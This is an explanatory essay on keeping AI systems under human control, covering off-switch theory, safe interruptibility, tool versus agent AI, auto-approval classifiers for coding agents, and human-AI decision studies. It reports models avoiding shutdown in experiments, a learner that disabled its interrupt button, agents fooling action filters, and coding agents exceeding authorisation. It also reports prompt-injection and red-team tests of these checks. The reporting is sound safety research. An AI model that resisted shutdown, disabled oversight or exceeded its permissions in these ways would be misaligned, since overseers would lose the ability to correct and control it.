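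*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that the best-performing robot obeys every order if and only if the person giving the orders is perfectly rational. When the person makes mistakes, a robot that sometimes disobeys can do better, because a fully obedient robot can never outperform the person.

Even a small chance of human error can make it better for an AI to act without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant called Rob that can book a hotel for Alice or ask her first. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking yields 40 on average, and asking yields 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by not asking. This limit is far below the 10% chance that the booking is bad, because a bad booking loses only 5 on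 average, while wrongly rejecting a good one loses 45.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask when Alice is more likely to be mistaken, provided Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without anyone having to write down their preferences correctly, and now someone has to give Rob correct initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard. Neth adds that a machine might not value new information at all. Under some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcome, a machine should avoid evidence that could mislead it. A machine that doubts its own ability to update its beliefs correctly can also have reason to refuse free information.

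### When the machine is wrong

Overconfidence is more dangerous than honest disagreement. Suppose a machine reports 99% confidence in actions that are good only 60% of the time, and the person errs 5% of the time. The machine will act without asking, because at that confidence it defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Acting yields an average payoff of 2, whereas deferring would have yielded 5.5. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine with no uncertainty will disable its off switch. The paper advises against building AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty.

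Uncertainty about human preferences does not help if the set of preferences the machine considers possible leaves something out. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) constructs cases in which programmers' errors in describing the possible preferences remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose a booking assistant can represent only preferences about price and comfort. If Alice refuses a cheap, comfortable hotel because its staff are on strike, no preference in the assistant's model explains her refusal, so the assistant may treat it as a mistake.

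A machine may also know things that the person does not, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work showing that this can lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown. A machine that can learn about people's preferences in some other way might disable the switch and gather that information before deciding, a gap that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged themselves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the machine gets its information as well as on how well calibrated it is. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee proper shutdown in a machine that learns preferences. Two of them are that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what those people have observed, and few workplaces would meet either.

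Carey proposes making shutdown depend on less, ideally on one small module that engineers can verify, instead of on everything the machine believes about people. Later proposals also try to avoid relying on uncertainty about preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a small set of separate safety values that rank above its task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) converts any ordinary goal into one under which the machine accepts shutdown without preventing or provoking it. These designs are less fragile, but they no longer support the argument that deferring is also the best way to do the task. A machine that always ranks its off switch above its task will sacrifice any amount of performance to keep the switch working.

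### Paying for indifference

Another approach is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in 2026 with agents that collect coins on a small grid. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses a similar game to show how neutrality can reduce what an agent collects. The game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button every time and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short one a single coin, the neutral agent would average about 50. Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the best possible result for each length of game, so the neutral agent would get a perfect score while collecting about half the coins it could have.

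Thorstad calls this a high safety tax and doubts that it is justified, because there is little evidence that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. In the most comprehensive study he found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models at the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining exactly how to shut down.

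Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions that conflicted with the task, and clearer instructions cost almost nothing. An off switch outside the model can cover the remaining cases, because it works whether or not the model cooperates. For ordinary software agents, clear instructions and an outside switch together seem to be better value than neutrality training, unless agents become able to interfere with the switch.

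### Learning despite interruptions

A machine that learns by trial and error can also learn from being interrupted. In a simulation in *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent earned rewards by staying on a blue square, and people could press a button to move it away. When they used the button during training, the agent learned to walk to it, disable it and return. Its total reward was 9,945, slightly below the maximum.

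Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, worked out when a learner avoids this. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and someone has to shut the robot down and bring it in. These interruptions reduce the average reward for carrying boxes to at most 0.5, so a robot that counts them as part of its task will learn to stay indoors.

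Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, behave differently here. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move that estimate towards a target:

- for Q-learning, **r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)**, taking the best available next action a′,
- for Sarsa, **r + γ·Q(s′, a′)**, where a′ is the action that actually came next.

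In both formulas, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is the discount on future rewards. If someone forces the robot to stop, Sarsa learns from the forced action and lowers the value it assigns to whatever led to it. Q-learning uses the best action the robot could have taken, so the interruption doesn't affect the values it learns. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Their fix, Safe Sarsa, learns from an action the robot would have chosen itself.

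The proof requires a finite environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The agent must also keep trying every action in every situation. If people always interrupted it at the same point, it could never learn what happens after that point. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the agent ignore some interruptions, with a probability that falls to zero over time. One schedule they allow sets this probability to 1/log(t) after t steps, so the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. Designers can multiply the probability by a small constant to make interruptions more reliable, but the agent then explores more slowly.

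Safe interruptibility also lowers performance. As long as the rain continues, the Q-learning robot keeps going outside and earns 0.5, while a robot that had adapted to the interruptions would earn 0.6 indoors. Safe interruptibility keeps the robot from learning the wrong job, but the robot still loses work to interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, but left open whether it holds for policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly to increase its reward. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that methods that simply maximise total reward can learn to avoid interruptions, for example by hiding from the overseer or disabling the switch. They mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter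 on its actions. Q-learning does not take such restrictions into account, but for the same reason it does not detect when it is damaging itself.

Developers mostly train language models with policy-search methods, so the theorem gives little assurance about today's agents. Interruptions cause further trouble when several agents learn together, because each agent also learns from how the others behave when interrupted. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restores the guarantee by having the agents discard what they observe during interruptions.

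### Tool AI

A system that never acts has less need of an off switch. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this kind of "tool AI" in 2011, with Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then explains that action to a person, along with its likely results and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Since programmers can usually separate calculating an action from carrying it out, Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default and to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

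A tool can still do harm through its advice. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out a plan's main drawback or present the plan too favourably. In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's idea, one commenter proposes that a tool should choose its answer separately from how it presents it, so that it never picks wording for the effect on the reader. The commenter admits that the more precisely one defines a tool, the less likely it is that nearly all powerful AI systems will fit the definition.

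*Tools want to become agents* raises another difficulty. When someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act.

### Why agents might win

Branwen gives two arguments that tools will lose to agents. The commercial one is that customers want finished work and people are slow. People don't want directions if a car can drive them to their destination. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs to make a decision, faster software can never make the system more than twice as fast.

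This disadvantage grows as the software improves. Suppose a job takes nine hours of computation and one hour of human review. Dropping the review saves 10% of the time. If the computation becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes with the review and under six minutes without it, so a competitor that drops the review is about twelve times faster. Human review makes little difference, though, when another step is much slower. If an AI system suggests a drug and the clinical trial takes five years, a week of review adds about 0.4% to the total time.

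People may also stop improving on the machine's choices. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Branwen reports that by about 2007 players were increasingly winning because their human opponents had made mistakes.

Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can always choose to just answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also decide which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. In statistics, experiments that adapt to early results can be more efficient than naive fixed designs by 50% or more.

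Much of this is true, but it doesn't show that people should stop approving actions in the outside world. Most of the choices on Branwen's list take place inside a computation or during training. A system could choose its own data, search for as long as is useful and then give its conclusion to a person. It would gain much of the extra intelligence but still lose to competitors wherever the person takes too long to read the conclusion. The argument that an agent is at least as good as a tool also assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which is the point in dispute.

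In 2019, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected advanced AI to develop as a large collection of specialised services, each with a limited task, budget and amount of time. One might design a chip, another test it, and others develop new services. Some would act, for example by driving a car, but no single system would need broad, lasting goals of its own. On this view, companies could automate almost everything, including AI research, without building an agent that might resist shutdown.

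Drexler's model gives up less performance than Karnofsky's because it limits the scope of each system instead of forbidding action. He acknowledged the danger of agents, whose importance he described as "assumed, not debated". *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* objects that anyone with the components of a safe system could probably use the same methods to build an unsafe agent. Even well-engineered safe services can therefore leave a competitor free to connect them into a less restrained system.

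### Agents by 2026

Branwen's commercial prediction has held up well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on agents that can plan and act across almost any task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives much the same explanation as Branwen, that agents make business sense and users want them. In his October 2025 talk *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, Bengio cited METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete had doubled every seven months, more than tripling each year.

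Agents are now used even in research, where one might expect an adviser to be enough. The Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from an idea to a finished paper by itself. One of the system's papers passed peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference in 2025, and *Nature* published the research behind the system in March 2026.

Branwen expected law, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once to slow the move away from tools, and never predicted that tools would vanish. That fits the drones in Ukraine, where software now does much of the flying but a person usually still chooses the target. Summer Yue's email agent also shows that customers sometimes want an assistant that waits for approval, though they don't always get one.

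The claim about intelligence is harder to test, because the same model can now be a tool or an agent depending on what its user allows it to do. Language models learned most of what they know by predicting text, without needing to act in the world, which supports Karnofsky's view. But Branwen notes that GPT-3 could already imitate agents after training only on prediction. Refusing to train a model to act is therefore not enough to keep it a tool.

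Drexler's picture is partly right too. Companies divide work among many AI processes with limited tasks, but those processes often run on the same general model. A flaw in that model can affect all of them, so dividing the work this way provides less safety than using independently built services would.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes Scientist AI, a predictor that does not imitate agents. One part of the system would generate theories to explain the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, staying uncertain where several theories fit. It would help human researchers and could also act as a guardrail that checks what agents are about to do. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it.

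LawZero's researchers divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and the pursuit of goals. They aim to keep the intelligence and remove the goals. They base this on the idea that a system can understand the world to any depth without preferring one outcome to another. A predictor with preferences might distort its forecasts to bring about a result, or to make the world easier to predict.

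The main result so far is theoretical. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case for a system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own. The work is meant to address the danger that training an AI to imitate people and achieve results will give it goals nobody intended. As with the off-switch theorem, the conclusion applies only to systems that satisfy the assumptions, and engineers still have to show that a large trained model does. No published test appears to compare a Scientist AI with a leading agent on the same work, so the size of any performance loss is unknown.

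Branwen's commercial argument applies fully to Scientist AI as a replacement for agents. A customer who wants working software will not be satisfied with a very accurate forecast of which program would work. Anyone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action.

The guardrail has better commercial prospects because customers can keep their agents. The Scientist AI would estimate the chance that each proposed action causes harm and block the action if that chance were too high. If a harmless action is worth 1 and a harmful one is worth −100, the guardrail should block anything with more than about a 1% chance of harm. Its probabilities have to be accurate, just as the robot's do in the off-switch game. If it estimates a 0.5% chance of harm when the true chance is 5%, it allows an action that loses about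 4 on average.

The guardrail also has to model the agent's plans well enough to predict their effects. If that takes a model as large as the agent, doing as much computation for every action, the guardrail would double the computing power needed. By comparison, OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power of the activity it monitors. Developers could reduce the computation by running the guardrail only on risky actions, but they would then need a less computationally intensive way to identify those actions.

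## Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents already have a guardrail similar to the one Bengio proposes, except that an ordinary language model does the checking. A coding agent writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, for example to test a program, install other people's code or delete a folder. A wrong command can destroy files or publish a password. At first these agents showed the user each command and waited for approval. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to hand most of these approvals to a second AI model, and Anthropic measured how often people and the model each stop a dangerous command.

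### From prompts to auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could originally read files freely but had to ask before changing them or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* mentions a few exceptions for harmless commands, such as one that prints text. The company relied on its users being programmers who could tell what a command would do. But constant prompts cause approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this fatigue set in within weeks. Users approved 93% of prompts in early 2026 and 97% by August.

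If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A better test is to show people a dangerous command and see whether they refuse it.

Anthropic first tried to reduce prompts with a sandbox, in which the operating system lets the agent change files only inside its project and blocks internet access by default. Because the agent can do less damage in the sandbox, it doesn't have to ask for permission as often, and the number of prompts fell by 84%. However, someone has to reconfigure the sandbox whenever a task needs more access. Users could also switch off all prompts, which was easier but much more dangerous.

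In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode as a compromise. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that, with the old prompts, people could not start a large task and walk away. In auto mode, routine actions go ahead without review, and a second model, called the classifier, reviews the riskier ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the first answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before making a final decision. It sees the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

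Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In late September, Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026) noted that a newer version made auto mode the default in general.

### One dangerous command per session

To compare auto mode with manual approval, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never actually ran. Anthropic then checked what auto mode did with the same commands. Its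 totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6%, because the testers refused just 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Those commands were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

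People also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue explains only part of the failure, because the testers were already missing five out of six dangerous commands near the start. Some may not have understood the commands or may have cared little about code that wasn't theirs.

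Developers protecting their own work might do much better than these testers, but they would have to be more than six times as vigilant to match auto mode. The testers also had a reason to be careful because they knew someone was evaluating them.

The study doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode would have refused. This matters because a reviewer that refused everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. In a separate test in March, Anthropic ran auto mode on 10,000 actions from its own employees' work and found that it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it was not blocking indiscriminately at the time. But the company later strengthened the classifier, so the 0.4% and 89% figures may describe different versions.

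The catch rate also depends on the kind of danger. In March Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what its user had authorised. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful each session was. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

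These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and they may have chosen manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every action by hand when the agent works on live systems. If many developers do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if both checks work equally well.

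The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so we can't tell which mode causes more harm overall without knowing what share of each mode's sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Then 0.063% of all manual sessions would contain serious harm, compared with 0.072% of all auto mode sessions.

The productivity figure has a similar weakness. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, developers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project). The keenest and busiest users probably adopted auto mode first, and they may already have been more productive. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure their size or quality. Auto mode very likely saves time, since Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it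 did under the old default, but it could increase finished work by much less than 25%.

Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a blocked action, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce the same number. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to know how many were dangerous.

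### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic commissioned two outside evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the classifier's miss rate across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%.

The other evaluation concerned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with all permission checks off, the average success rate against Claude was only 0.09%. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so this test gives little evidence about what auto mode adds. Simon Willison, a software developer who has long warned about prompt injection, accepted in *Auto mode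 is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he wanted more independent confirmation, and still preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Two independent tests produced less favourable results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests that left it partly unclear what the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions overall and 70.3% of those that the classifier reviewed, and it blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be near the limits of what the user had authorised. They also ran the test in April, before much of Anthropic's later work on the classifier.

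Still, their result shows that auto mode's catch rate can fall very far when a request is vague. Users then have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant. The study with 1,053 testers could not measure this advantage, since the dangerous commands were obvious and the work was not the testers' own.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several checks on 682 coding tasks where a careless agent could cause damage, such as leaking a password. They also built Caper, a check that runs each command in a sealed environment, shows a reviewing model what the command did, and undoes the command's effects if the model rejects them.

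| Check | Tasks ending in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| Caper in the benchmark's own software | 6.7% | 48.6% |

(In the remaining tasks, the agent refused, stopped to ask or simply failed without causing harm.)

Wu and colleagues used other companies' models as both the agent and auto mode's classifier, so the 14.8% does not measure Anthropic's product as customers use it. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which differ only in the check. Caper's version reduced harm by about a third, and the agent completed slightly more tasks. A typical review took about three seconds, and the reviewing model cost roughly two cents per task, almost the same as when it reviewed commands without seeing their effects.

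Compared with no approval at all, Caper prevented 13 harmful results per 100 tasks in the benchmark's own software but lost about nine safe completions. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the damage from a harmful result is at least 0.7 times the value of a completed task. Leaked passwords and deleted data usually do that much damage.

### What the two kinds of review are worth

These catch rates can go into the formula for the net gain from a check. Suppose that a harmful command does $1,000 of damage and that blocking a harmless one wastes $1. Suppose too that a person spends ten seconds on each prompt, which costs 25 cents at $90 an hour, and that an automatic review costs one cent, including the delay. People catch 13.6% of harmful commands, and we assume in their favor that they never refuse a harmless one. Auto mode catches 89% and has a false alarm rate of 0.4%.

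| Harmful commands | Net gain per command from manual prompts | Net gain per command from auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1.11 | $8.89 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −$0.11 | $0.88 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$0.24 | $0.08 |

Manual prompts break even when about one command in 540 is harmful, and auto mode breaks even at about one in 64,000. If people caught 68% of harmful commands, five times the testers' rate, prompts would break even at about one in 2,700. They would still be much worse value than auto mode, mainly because each manual review costs 25 times as much. Using the 17% miss rate from March instead of 11% hardly changes the result for auto mode.

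However, with Ji and colleagues' rates and one harmful command in 1,000, auto mode would lose about two cents per command. It is therefore better than no check only if false alarms remain rare in ordinary work.

### Users switch off a costly check

Many users had already decided the prompts were not worth the trouble. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts disabled. About half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules to approve some commands in advance, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

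Dropping the prompts can be reasonable, because the check is expensive and, in practice, weak. In the example with one harmful command in 1,000, a user who reviews as badly as the testers saves 11 cents per command by disabling them. The user or the user's employer also bears much of the damage when an agent deletes the wrong files, so people who disable the prompts are mostly not ignoring harm to others.

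Designers therefore have a reason to accept a lower catch rate if that keeps people from turning the check off. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% and raised the miss rate to 17%. If a quarter of users turned off a one-stage version because of its false alarms, it would catch 70% of harmful actions across all users. The two-stage version would catch 83% if everyone kept it on. OpenAI made a similar choice when it trained a model to review code, accepting a somewhat lower catch rate because people bypass defences that are slow or noisy.

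### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a comparable feature for its coding agent, Codex, about a month after Anthropic announced auto mode. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, and the other three reached a person.

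Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real cases because the companies used different tests. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

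Both companies had heard the same complaints from users, so the similar timing doesn't prove that one was reacting to the other. But they do compete over how long an agent can work alone. Anthropic advertises agents that run overnight, and OpenAI says a team of expert agents cannot stop every few minutes to ask permission. A company that required users to approve each command would have a noticeably slower product.

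Competition has also given companies reasons to improve the automatic check. Anthropic published the comparison with Codex when it made auto mode the default, and it stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's computation. Companies have less competitive reason to address dangers that customers can't observe. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make harmful requests that look innocent.

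### Are people still in control?

With auto mode, most users are on the loop, supervising the agent, instead of in the loop, approving each action. Experienced users were moving this way before the default changed. Anthropic studied the trend in early 2026, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces that work. New users let Claude act without manual approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Some of the increase may come from users adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learned the product.

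According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users. They were still supervising the agent. A typical stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, but the longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, and few people will watch an agent for that long. Anthropic acknowledges that users must be technical and attentive to notice an agent going off course, and that this becomes harder when several agents work at once.

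Another possibility is to focus people's attention on plans rather than single actions. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. This makes sense, because a person who cannot judge an obscure command may still know what they want built. There are also far fewer plans than commands, so approving them takes less time.

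But the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, since users may also reject a plan because it misses the point or because they have changed their minds. Nobody appears to have put a harmful step into a plan to see how often people notice it, as Anthropic did with single commands. An agent can also make a dangerous mistake while carrying out a sensible plan, so its actions still need some check.

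People may defer to the agent on larger decisions too. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. They chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, even though that option was chosen at random and so was no more likely to be better. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since such decisions often have several reasonable answers. But the agent strongly influenced choices that were formally the analysts' to make, and asking people to approve plans could have the same weakness.

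Auto mode leaves people several ways to take back control. They can forbid particular actions in every mode, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists some that Claude Code does not approve automatically, such as deleting critical folders. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system returns to manual approval. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to be wrongly blocked 20 times, so a return to manual approval will often mean that the agent keeps trying something questionable. People who see only a few prompts may take them more seriously, but the testers did poorly early in their sessions, which suggests that fewer prompts alone will not be enough.

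Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Suppose a careful review takes one minute, or $1.50 at the earlier wage, and catches 90% of the harmful commands that auto mode misses. The review is worth adding when the chance that a command is harmful, multiplied by the damage it would cause, exceeds about $15. That means at least one command in 66 must be harmful if a mistake costs $1,000, or one in 66,000 if it costs $1 million.

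The engineer at Gusto reasons in much the same way, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health also manually approve messages before Claude sends them to other people on their behalf. One of them said he doesn't like Claude to act for him when he is communicating with someone else.

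## Doctors and AI deciding together

The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands were checking unfamiliar code in someone else's project. Doctors train for years to make the decisions they review, so medicine is a fairer test of whether adding a person to an AI system makes its decisions better or worse.

### When the person helps

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, in medicine and other fields. Each experiment measured how people did alone, how AI did alone and how the two did together. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The sign depends on the baseline, as it did for the hypothetical insurance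 clerk. It also depends on the task and on who is stronger:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People are better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI is better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text or image | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

One team of researchers tested people on two tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also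 better at judging when to overrule the AI, though they did not test this.

Diagnosis is mostly a decision task, and AI is getting better at it, so this pattern casts doubt on the value of doctors' reviews. But the averages combine experiments with very different results, many participants were students or online workers, and most of the AI systems were much weaker than today's.

Studies of newer systems mostly fit the pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians six complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with ordinary reference sources had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression,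 but the trial didn't measure why they gained so little.

Outside medicine, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI deciding alone did better than every combination of people and AI. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports a clinical trial of certified diagnostic software that saved doctors time but made their diagnoses no more accurate.

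### Mammography in Sweden

The best evidence for combining doctors and AI comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this procedure or to reading with AI support. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists saw the AI's assessment while reading.

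Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Sánchez gives these figures:

| | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

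Radiologists with AI support found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and their reading workload fell by 44%. If standard reading takes two readings per scan, this cut means only about 12% of the scans with AI support got a second reader.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% needs careful interpretation. Per 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found about 140 more cancers, but only about 21 fewer surfaced between screenings, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed hidden at least until the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or such overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread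 to the lymph nodes.

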